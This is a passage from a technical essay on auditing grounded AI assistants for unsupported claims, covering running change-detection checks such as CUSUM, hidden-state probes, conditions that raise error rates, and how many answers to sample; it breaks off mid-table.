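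Length alone is not a reliable guide either. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that the relationship between errors and passage length differed from model to model. Some models made more errors on shorter passages, often because they added details of their own. Few of FaithBench's passages are over 400 words, so it doesn't show what happens in long answers. An operator has to measure the pattern on the service's own answers.

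### Checking only part of a long answer

An auditor who reads only the beginning of each answer will underestimate the error rate. Suppose the invented assistant gives long answers, 2% of which are unfaithful, with one short unsupported claim in each. If the claim is equally likely to appear anywhere in the answer, an auditor who reads only the first fifth will find errors in 0.4% of answers. If errors tend to come late, the figure will be even lower, and the auditor can't tell by how much.

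Choosing a random fifth of each answer solves part of this problem. Every unsupported claim then has the same one-in-five chance of being read, wherever it is, so multiplying the number found by five gives an unbiased estimate of the number of unsupported claims in the sampled answers. It doesn't give the number of unfaithful answers, because errors cluster, and an answer with errors in two different fifths is twice as likely to be caught as an answer with one error. To estimate the share of unfaithful answers, the reviewer should read whole answers, but can stop at the first unsupported claim in each.

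A reviewer who only wants to find errors might start at the end of an answer, though the advantage is modest. If we treat the amount by which each part's score falls short of 1 as its unsupported content, the last fifth of GPT-4o mini's summaries in the table contained 26% of the total, compared with 20% under an even spread.

An automated checker can also skip the end of an answer without anyone noticing. Itkin's detector cuts off everything after 512 tokens. This does little harm on RAGTruth, where 97% of answers are shorter, but on a 2,000-word summary it would leave most of the text unchecked, including the part where Yang and colleagues found the lowest scores.

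## How quickly a running check notices the first unsupported words

Most checkers check an answer after the model has finished it. If the assistant shows its text word by word, the user may already have read the unsupported part. A running check examines each token as the model produces it and raises an alarm when the source no longer seems to support the text. The software can then stop the answer, mark the doubtful words or have the model start again.

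The alarm should come soon after the first unsupported words but seldom before them, and these aims conflict. A check that raised an alarm at the first token of every answer would never be late, but would interrupt every faithful answer. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and factories have long used their solutions for quality control. Itkin's work on onsets applies the same theory to grounded models.

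### Delay and false alarms

The detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. In the gym assistant's answer about refunds, the onset is the sixth token, "30". An alarm at the ninth token, "joining", has a delay of three.

The average run length to a false alarm is the average number of supported tokens that a check reads before it raises an alarm by mistake. To measure it, Itkin joined the faithful answers in RAGTruth's test set into one stream, so that a run could be longer than a single answer. Itkin then ran each detector over the stream and divided the number of tokens by the number of alarms.

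### Adding up the evidence

One token rarely gives enough evidence for an alarm, so a check can add up the evidence from several. It takes some measurements x of each token, such as whether the word appears in the source, and turns them into a score:

score = ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

Here p₁(x) is how likely those measurements are for an unsupported token, and p₀(x) is how likely they are for a supported one. A score of 2.1 means that the measurements are about eight times as likely for an unsupported token as for a supported one. A negative score is evidence that the token is supported.

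CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds each new score to a running sum S, resets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h

Suppose the gym's assistant writes "You will receive a full refund, paid within five working days", and the unsupported text begins at "paid". With six invented scores and a threshold of 4.6, the rule works like this:

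| Token | Score | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| full | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| refund | −2.0 | −2.7 | 0 |
| paid | 2.1 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| within | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| five | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at "five", after a delay of two tokens. The plain sum is still far below the threshold because the earlier supported words lowered it. In a longer answer, 50 supported tokens could lower a plain sum so much that it would never reach the threshold. Resetting the sum to zero makes the delay depend much less on how long the answer stayed faithful.

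### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any rule of this kind can react. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, he also showed that CUSUM comes as close to the limit as any rule can when the required run length is very long. The limit is:

delay ≥ ln(run length) / D

D is the divergence between unsupported and supported tokens, which is the average score of an unsupported token when the check knows p₁ and p₀ exactly. The reasoning is that a run length of 100 requires about ln 100 = 4.6 nats of evidence before an alarm, and each unsupported token supplies D nats on average. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats for the companion paper's 33 measurements, so the shortest possible delay is

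ln 100 / 3.5 = 4.6 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

This figure is approximate. Itkin's estimate of D assumes that each measurement follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. A method without that assumption gave 2.8 nats, which raises the limit to 1.6 tokens. The real limit is probably higher, because several of the measurements are running averages. Neighboring tokens therefore partly repeat the same evidence.

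*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that Lorden's worst-case result assumes the least favorable position for the change and the least favorable data before it, whereas a later criterion by Moshe Pollak averages over the earlier data. A similar limit holds for Pollak's criterion. Both limits are exact only as the run length grows without bound, so they are approximate for a run as short as 100 tokens.

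An operator also doesn't know p₁ and p₀ exactly. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, derived a limit for cases where each is known only to belong to some family of distributions. The limit has the same form, but D is replaced by the divergence of the new distribution from the "before" distribution that is hardest to tell apart from it. That divergence can't be larger than D, so uncertainty about normal text can lengthen the shortest possible delay but not shorten it.

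### Five detectors on RAGTruth

Itkin tested how close five detectors come to 1.3 tokens on RAGTruth's test answers, giving all five the same 33 measurements. One was a CUSUM that modeled the measurements with simple bell curves. Two others judged each token separately, one with a linear formula and one with 500 small decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns. The last two used a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. One raised an alarm when the network's output for a token was high enough, and the other added up the outputs with CUSUM.

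Itkin set the thresholds so that the detectors had the same run length. At 100 tokens, the results were:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with bell curves | about 41 tokens | not given |
| Linear, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

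The fastest detector took about nine times as long as the theoretical limit. Unsupported spans in this collection average about 11 tokens, so the first span has usually ended by the time the alarm comes.

These delays leave out the onsets that a detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, about half the length of an average answer.

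An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, so a stricter threshold can catch more onsets by reducing early alarms. This probably explains why the share caught by the recurrent network with CUSUM rose with stricter thresholds, from 19% at a run length of 50 to 24% at 100 and 32% at 200.

Suppose, for comparison, that an alarm ignores the text and goes off with a probability of 1% at each token, and that an answer has 120 tokens with its onset at the 50th. The first alarm would come at or after the onset 31% of the time. Its average delay in those cases would be 31 tokens, or 58 with misses counted. The linear detector did about this well. Real onsets fall at many different positions, so the match may be partly luck, but the comparison shows that a detector can catch about 30% of onsets at this run length without responding to the text. The recurrent detectors' short delays are better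 evidence that they respond to unsupported text.

### Where the speed came from

Most of the recurrent network's lead came from scoring each token better, rather than from its memory of earlier tokens. Replacing the linear formula with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the decision trees cut it by another 4.5, to 13.4. Switching to the recurrent network cut it by only 1.9 more, a difference that could be due to chance. When Itkin retrained the detectors from five different random starting points, CUSUM still cut the delay by 3.4 tokens, but the network's further reduction fell to 0.9.

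The quality of the scores also explains much of the remaining gap between the observed delay and the limit. The measurements contain an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token, but the network's scores capture only 0.78. Replacing D with 0.78 in the formula gives a delay of 4.6/0.78 = 5.9 tokens. The observed delay of 11.5 tokens is still about twice as long, and the theory does not explain the difference well. The network's scores change slowly from one token to the next, and the standard correction for this predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long.

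Itkin tried several ways to get more out of the scores:

- **Recalibration.** Multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing, because the threshold must grow by the same factor to keep the run length at 100, and the alarm then comes at the same token. A more flexible adjustment raised the evidence per token only from 0.78 to 0.87 nats.
- **Repeated sampling.** For the answers by Llama 2 7B, Itkin included SelfCheckGPT's entailment scores, based on five extra answers to each question, as a further measurement. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence, but the retrained detector did not make use of it. With misses counted, the delay was 51.3 tokens before and 52.6 after.
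- **A new training objective.** Itkin penalized the network for scores that varied a lot on supported tokens. The scores became steadier, but the gap between supported and unsupported tokens shrank in proportion, and the delay hardly moved (55.4 tokens before, 54.9 after).

The measurements themselves seem to be the obstacle. A sum of scores mainly detects a shift in the average, but Itkin estimates that the averages of the raw measurements account for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. Most of it comes from differences in how widely the measurements vary. A detector designed to respond to these differences caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best token-by-token detector, with a similar delay, though only on answers from models with public weights.

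### How far to trust the result

One author ran the experiment on one collection, and the models that wrote the answers are now old. The experiment covers only the first onset in each answer, so it doesn't show how a detector should restart after an unsupported span ends. This doesn't matter for a service that stops the answer at the first alarm.

A more serious doubt is whether the detectors could run live at all. The measurements listed in Itkin's companion paper include the token's relative position in the answer, which depends on the answer's final length. They also include entailment scores that are computed for the whole sentence and assigned to every token in it. When a real running check reaches "paid", the model has not yet generated "five working days" at the end of the sentence, so the check can't use a score that depends on those words. If the onset experiment used these measurements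 unchanged, its delays are too short.

Finding the onset of unsupported text is hard even with the full text available. The companion paper's two-way network found 30% of the real onsets, and only 17% of the onsets it marked were within three words of a real one. A simpler network that uses nearby words found 52% of the real onsets, but only 15% of its marks were right.

### What one false alarm per 100 tokens means in use

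A run length of 100 sounds like a false-alarm rate of 1%, but that rate applies to tokens, and users see answers. If alarms are independent, the chance that a faithful answer of 120 tokens sets off at least one is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's answers are all 120 tokens long. The check would interrupt about 6,900 of its 9,800 faithful answers a day. If it caught the first unsupported words as often as Itkin's fastest detector, it would catch them in 48 of the 200 unfaithful answers. Real false alarms probably cluster in the same answers, so fewer answers would be interrupted, but the operator would still have to switch the check off.

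The run length would have to be about 2,340 tokens for the check to interrupt only 5% of faithful answers, which is the invented checker's false-positive rate. The delay would grow slowly under the formula, because it depends on the logarithm of the run length. The theoretical limit rises only from 1.3 to 2.2 tokens, and the predicted delay at the 0.78 nats per token that the network delivered rises from 5.9 to 9.9 tokens. But the formula assumes that the unsupported text continues until the alarm, and at least half of the spans in RAGTruth would end before then. Itkin's longest tested run length was 200, at which the same calculation gives interruptions in 45% of faithful answers.

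Other methods limit false alarms over a whole run instead of for each token, which is closer to what an operator wants. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for programs that check the work of AI agents step by step. In its tests, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on every dataset, but sometimes exceeded it when the checking program's own scores were used directly. A whole-run limit is easier to understand, but it adds no evidence about where the unsupported text begins.

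### Probes of the model's internal states

Itkin's measurements all come from outside the model that writes the answer. At each of its layers, that model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This takes almost no extra computation while the model is writing, so a probe suits a running check.

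In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation. The labels matched a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test, the labeling process found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

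On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90. Those additions can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues tested a penalty for departing from the original model. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty kept the model's behavior almost unchanged, and the probe had an AUC of 0.89.

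The probes look better by AUC than they would in use. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the stronger version caught 72% of the invented ones. At that rate, a correct answer with 20 supported details would set off at least one false alarm 88% of the time, if the false alarms were independent. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's score was too high and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

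They did not report a delay in tokens. Their training method rewards a probe for a high score on any one token of an invented detail, because often only part of the detail is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last digits. An alarm may therefore come at the end of a name or date, which is still much sooner than 11 tokens after the unsupported words begin.

However, these probes check facts about the world, not agreement with a source. The models answered from memory, and Obeso and colleagues state that they did not target answers that contradict a given document. If the gym's assistant replaces 14 days with 30, a probe trained to spot invented names may miss the change because both figures are ordinary numbers.

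### Whether probes work for grounded answers

The evidence on grounded models conflicts. In the companion paper, Itkin trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and tested each on that model's own RAGTruth answers. Simple probes had a token-level AUC of only 0.54 and 0.57, while the 33 outside measurements reached 0.77 and 0.83. Searching all 32 layers of Llama 2 did not find a better layer. Itkin concluded that the models' hidden states don't reliably show which tokens are unsupported.

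Furumai and colleagues got much better results from the same collection. An ordinary probe had a token-level AUC of 0.88 to 0.89, and CORTEX reached 0.92 to 0.94. CORTEX has a model read the answer once with the retrieved documents and once without, then uses the difference between each token's two hidden states. They tested only answers to questions, which are also the easiest part of RAGTruth for Itkin's detector. They used mostly newer models to read the answers, and trained on answers from all six of RAGTruth's models instead of one. These differences could explain some of the gap between 0.57 and 0.88, but the gap is very large.

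Other work supports the more favorable view. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used simple probes on the hidden states of a separate model that read the source and the text. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the probes had an F1 score of 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on artificial contradictions. With a larger Gemma model, the score on the contradictions rose to 0.84. Hidden states therefore probably do indicate when text is unsupported, though less clearly when it contradicts the source than when it adds to it.

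CORTEX works on finished answers because its smoothing step uses the tokens on both sides of each token. The earlier steps use only the text up to the current token. Without smoothing, its AUC with one of the three reading models was 0.916 instead of 0.937, so a live version might perform almost as well, though Furumai and colleagues did not test one.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* traces which earlier passages influenced each part of an answer. Unsupported parts tended to draw more on the model's own earlier text and less on the source. The tracing is too slow for a running check because it requires a compute-heavy backward calculation for every token.

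### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret one by one, since each contributes to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of these features match something a person can recognize.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features to detect unfaithful answers. Their detector, RAGLens, records each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer. It keeps the features that are most informative about whether an answer is faithful and adds up their separate effects. On RAGTruth, it had an AUC of 0.84 for answers by Llama 2 7B and 0.90 for answers by Llama 2 13B.

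One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on numbers and times that the source did not support, such as "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source gave no age. Another was active on words taken from the source, and it lowered the estimated risk. A feature like the first might respond to the gym assistant's "five working days". Unlike an ordinary probe, these features let a reviewer see which one triggered the alarm and at which words.

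The features carry over unevenly between tasks. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on summaries had an AUC of 0.83 on answers to questions, but one trained on business descriptions had only 0.54 on summaries.

RAGLens judges whole answers, so its results don't measure how long it takes to notice the first unsupported words. In principle it could run live, because the highest value so far can only stay the same or rise as the model writes. But for the same reason, longer faithful answers would set off more false alarms.

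### Checking before the user sees the text

How much a detector gains from waiting for more text depends on the task. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a hidden-state detector on partial answers to exam questions. Its AUC rose by only 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer and the full text, so most of the warning was available almost at once. But the detector predicts whether an answer will be wrong without locating the error, and the questions came without sources.

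For short answers, an operator can avoid the delay by holding the text back until a check has run on all of it. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested a check that could work this way. A separate model reads the source, the question and the finished answer, and a simple probe scores the answer from the average of that model's hidden states over the answer's tokens. On RAGTruth's test answers, the AUC was 0.88 with the smallest reading model and 0.89 with the largest. One check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center processor. Because the reading model is separate, the method also works for commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see.

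Asking the same reading models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported worked much worse, with AUCs from 0.42 to 0.73. Combining the best probe with LettuceDetect raised the AUC to 0.92.

The user has to wait for the whole answer, which matters little for 120 tokens but more for 2,000 words. With long answers, the operator could check and release one sentence at a time, though Rathmayr and colleagues did not test their probe on partial answers. Holding the text back also doesn't remove false alarms. For the two tested models with the fewest unfaithful answers, about 10%, the probe's F1 score at the standard threshold was only about 0.40, and the invented assistant has an even lower rate of unfaithful answers, 2%.

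## Conditions in which unsupported claims become more common

A grounded model can follow its source on most questions and still fail often on one kind of question. Suppose the invented assistant's document search works badly for 5% of questions, and 15% of the answers to those questions are unfaithful. Those 500 answers a day then include 75 of the 200 unfaithful ones, and only 1.3% of the other 9,500 answers are unfaithful. An operator who knew this would repair the search before changing the model.

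### When the passages lack the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether wrong answers come from poor passages or from poor use of good ones. They define a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the passages. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

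The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the gym's outdated timetable is sufficient for a question about Sunday opening. It also doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so an auditor can sort logged questions by sufficiency before looking at the assistant's replies.

Joren and colleagues did this sorting with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human labels on 107 of 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and passages. That accuracy is good, but the errors would still distort an audit. If a tenth of a service's questions lacked sufficient passages and the model made mistakes at the same rate, about four in ten of the answers it put in the "insufficient" group would belong in the "sufficient" group.

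They then gave several models questions from three public collections. In one of these, Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context. The larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well when the passages were sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they weren't. Giving the models passages also made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since many of the passages did contain the answer.

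The models also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time, and others needed a fact that the model remembered from training. Joren and colleagues counted these answers as successes, but an auditor checking them against the source would count many as unsupported. The share of unsupported answers when context is insufficient is therefore higher than the share of wrong ones.

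The models also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, and usually did so more often than they declined to answer, so better retrieval would not have prevented every error. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer didn't solve the problem. A separate filter worked better. It combined the sufficiency rating with the model's stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer, and raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%.

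These models are now old, but a small test from September 2026 suggests that the weakness persists. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* compares programs that extract facts from web pages. The company, which runs a marketplace for AI services, made 42 pairs of pages that differ by one row. Only one page in each pair has the requested fact, but both contain a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" when the request is for the current price. Testing on both pages catches a program that always returns nothing, which would look perfect on the incomplete pages alone.

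When told to leave a field empty if its value wasn't on the page, and not to guess, 16 language models together invented a value in 20.2% of the scored cases where it was missing. Without that instruction, they did so in 70.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 1 of 36 cases to 14, and Sonnet 5 from 5 to 24. With one run per model, the exact ranking means little, but the effect of the instruction is far too large to be chance. An operator who shortens a prompt could remove such an instruction without realizing how much it reduces invented values.

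### When passages conflict

A passage can conflict with what the model learned in training, but the two usually agree, so an ordinary test can't show which one the model is using. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early solution, in which researchers replaced every mention of the right answer in a passage with another name. If the model still gives the original name, it can't have come from the passage.

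An operator can do the same with a test copy of the documents. If the gym changes "14 days" to "23 days" in the copy, a faithful assistant answers 23. An assistant that answers 14, or 30 because many other gyms allow 30, is relying on its training. The test should alter several facts, since a model may follow an unusual number and still ignore an unusual name.

Passages can also conflict, as the gym's current rules and old help page do. Joren and colleagues treat contradictory passages as insufficient unless they contain enough to tell which answer applies. If one page is about a Mia who plays basketball and another is about a Mia who plays volleyball, they don't really conflict as long as they make clear which Mia is which. In the gym's case, a date on each page might be enough.

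It is less clear how much conflicts in the sources raise the rate of unsupported claims. Ding and colleagues' collection and FaithBench leave out inconsistent sources, and the review of high-entropy failures covered only failures, so it can't give a rate. An operator could measure the effect directly by finding answers whose passages disagree, removing the outdated passage and asking the same questions again.

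### Very long inputs

A longer input is more likely to contain the answer, but only up to a point. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly. Raising the limit further to 10,000 tokens gave the model more text to process but barely changed that share.

It is less clear whether longer sources make unsupported claims more common. Rates on Vectara's leaderboard were generally higher for longer articles, but FaithBench, which used shorter passages, found no consistent pattern.

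*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated in August 2026) tests this more directly, using 204 questions about a figure that the target document doesn't contain, with other material at the beginning, middle and end of the input. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%, so long inputs are a much bigger problem for some recent models than for others. These are overall scores, so they don't show the length at which a model begins to fail. To find that length, an operator would have to ask the same questions with the same relevant passage while adding more and more unrelated text around it.

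### Later turns of a conversation

Each new turn adds the assistant's own earlier answers to its input. Suppose the gym's assistant has wrongly told a member that the refund period is 30 days. The member then asks, "I joined on 1 May, so what's my last day?" The assistant may answer 31 May instead of the correct date, 15 May, even if the retriever has supplied the correct rule again.

HALLUHARD, the test of models that must cite their sources, measures how errors develop over several turns. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. For the research questions, they used papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. After each of the first two answers, another language model read the conversation and asked a natural follow-up question, so each conversation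 had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

To judge an answer, a model first extracts its claims and their references. The researchers drew five claims per answer at random. For each claim, the judge searches the web in up to five rounds, downloads the full text of promising pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so. It then checks whether the cited work exists with the details given and whether it supports the claim. Partial support counts as a failure. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead checks them for invented packages, imports and function calls, and fails the whole answer if it finds any.

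Two postgraduates each spent about ten hours checking the judge on ten answers to research questions, which contained just over 120 claims. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of contents, while the two people had agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% respectively. SAFE, an older automatic method that reads only search-engine snippets, reached 81.8% on contents. The difference is about seven claims, so this check makes the advantage of reading the full text plausible but does not firmly establish it. High agreement can also be easy to get when most claims fail. If 80% of the claims were unsupported, a judge that rejected everything would agree with people 80% of the time.

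The main results below come from 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and 200 in programming. The figures are percentages of claims, except in programming, where they are percentages of answers.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
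| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search helped most on research and medicine. The slight rises for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Opus 4.5 on programming could be due to chance. Both models have since had successors.

Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making claims match the works they cited. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains part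 of the difference between the two models. A company's assistant has the same problem if its retriever returns a document's title and summary but not the page with the details.

Error rates rose over the three turns on legal, research and medical questions, and fell on programming questions. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from first answers to research questions reappeared in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20.5%), and DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated 16 of 433 (3.7%). These models had no web search.

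Repetition on this scale can't account for most later errors. If GPT-5.2 made as many wrong references in each later turn as in the first, and repeated those 34 in both later turns, repeats would be about a fifth of the later total. For DeepSeek's model, they would be less than a tenth. An early mistake can also lead to a different mistake later, which this count doesn't include. *SoK* describes the same danger in agents that search repeatedly, where an unsupported claim in an intermediate step can shape the next search.

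The fall in the error rate for programming suggests that changes in the questions, rather than the conversation history, may explain the trends. Fan and colleagues observed that programming conversations began with broad requests and narrowed to a single function or error message, which left less room for invention. In the other fields, the follow-up questions may have become harder, perhaps because they asked for details that few documents mention. To separate the two causes, an auditor could rewrite third-turn questions so that they make sense alone, then ask them with the same passages but no prior conversation. If the error rate stays the same, the conversation history is not the cause.

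Obscure facts were a problem even in single questions. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented than when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because a model's training data usually contains some trace of a real item, so a guess has some chance of being right. This gives operators a reason to sample rarely used documents as a separate group.

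### Finding the boundary in an audit

An operator can use answers that people have already checked to find conditions in which unsupported claims are more common. The log needs to include the condition, such as the turn number, the input length or the retrieval score (the retriever's measure of how well a passage matches the question). The operator then groups the checked answers by condition and estimates each group's error rate.

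Suppose the operator of the invented assistant has 100 checked answers in each of four groups, sorted by the score of the best passage. The last column gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which work well for small counts.

| Best retrieval score | Unfaithful answers in 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
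| Below 0.6 | 15 | 9.3% to 23.3% |

The last two intervals overlap slightly, between 9.3% and 9.8%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the two groups may well have the same rate. The difference between them is 11 percentage points, and its own 95% interval is

11 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 11 ± 8

or 3 to 19 points, which excludes zero. If the two rates were really equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1.4% of the time. The first three groups, on the other hand, can't be told apart with so few errors.

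The operator can place the boundary by fitting a model with one error rate above a breakpoint score and another below it. The best breakpoint is the one that makes the observed counts most probable. Here it is 0.6, with error rates of 2.3% above and 15% below. The counts are about 18 times as probable with that breakpoint as with one at 0.7.

A gradual rise fits just as well, however. The usual curve for a rate r that changes with a condition x is the logistic curve:

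ln(r / (1 − r)) = a + b × x

If x numbers the groups from 1 to 4, the best fit has b ≈ 1.08, so the odds of an unfaithful answer roughly triple from each group to the next. The curve predicts 0.6, 1.9, 5.3 and 14.2 unfaithful answers, very close to the actual 1, 2, 4 and 15. We can tell from the 400 answers that unfaithful answers are more common at low scores, but not whether there is a sharp boundary at 0.6. The shape of the rise matters if the operator wants the assistant to decline to answer below some score. A cutoff of 0.6 is the obvious choice if the boundary is sharp, but if the rise is gradual, any cutoff is a compromise between errors and lost answers.

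Collecting enough answers from a rare condition also takes a long time. If 5% of questions have scores below 0.6, a daily random sample of 100 answers includes about five answers to such questions, so collecting 100 of them takes about 20 days. The operator can collect them sooner by sampling that group more heavily.

### Chance patterns and hard questions

An operator who looks at enough groups will find one that seems bad. Suppose none of 20 conditions has any effect, and the operator tests each of them separately, with a 5% chance of a false finding every time. The chance of at least one false finding is then

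1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

One protection is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each result must have a probability below 0.25%. The gap between the last two retrieval groups, with a probability of 1.4%, would pass if it were the only comparison the operator had planned, but not if it were the most striking of 20. Moving the group limits until the contrast looks best has the same effect as running more tests. The simplest remedy is to treat the first finding as tentative and check it on a new sample with the same group limits.

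New data won't show whether a condition causes the errors, though. Suppose the assistant gives unfaithful answers to 1% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, in every turn. If 10% of first-turn questions and 60% of third-turn questions are hard, the error rate rises from 1.9% in the first turn to 6.4% in the third. The same increase will appear in every new sample, but shortening conversations wouldn't help, because the increase comes from harder questions rather than the later turn.

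Retrieval scores have the same weakness, because an unusual question tends to get a low score and may also be hard to answer even from a perfect passage. Comparing questions of similar difficulty helps, if someone can label difficulty without knowing which answers failed. A stronger test keeps the question and changes only the condition, as Earn an Honest Dollar did with its pairs of pages. The operator could take 100 questions with low scores, have a person find the right passage for each, and run them again with those passages. If the error rate falls from 15% to 3%, poor retrieval caused most of the errors. If it stays near 15%, the questions themselves are hard and better retrieval won't help much.

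A condition that is correlated with errors without causing them is still useful for choosing which answers people should read. The checker may raise more false alarms on long inputs or on claims that combine several passages, so flags can become more common under those conditions even if the model's error rate stays the same.

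## How many answers to sample

An operator may check a deployed model's answers to intercept bad ones, to find at least one example of a fault, or to estimate how common unfaithful answers are. A sample large enough for one aim can be far too small for another. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 are unfaithful, and its operator checks a random 1%. Assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes.

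### Intercepting bad answers

The number of unfaithful answers an audit catches is proportional to the sampling rate. A random 1% sample contains about two of the 200 unfaithful answers, and the other 198 or so reach users unchecked. To catch half of the 200, the operator would have to check half of all answers.

Even those two have usually reached the user before the check runs. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the maker of a monitoring tool, explains that the tool's checks score an answer after the application has sent it, so a check meant to stop an answer has to be part of the application. Arize's *Filters, Scope, and Cadence*, the documentation for another tool, recommends checking 100% of answers to detect rare failures. The small classifier FaithLens could check all 10,000 answers for about $7 a day, but a real checker with a false-positive rate of 5%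 would also hold back 490 faithful answers a day.

### Finding one example

If a share p of all answers is unfaithful, the chance that n randomly chosen answers include at least one unfaithful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of answers are unfaithful, one day's sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affects only 0.1% of answers, the chance is 9.5%. A checker with 80% sensitivity catches only some of the unfaithful answers. At the 2% error rate, it correctly flags 1.6% of all answers, so the chance of catching at least one in the sample falls from 87% to 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%.

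To have a 95% chance of finding an example, the operator needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) answers:

| Share of answers with the fault | Chance of finding one in 100 | Answers needed for a 95% chance | The same, with 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 | 74 |
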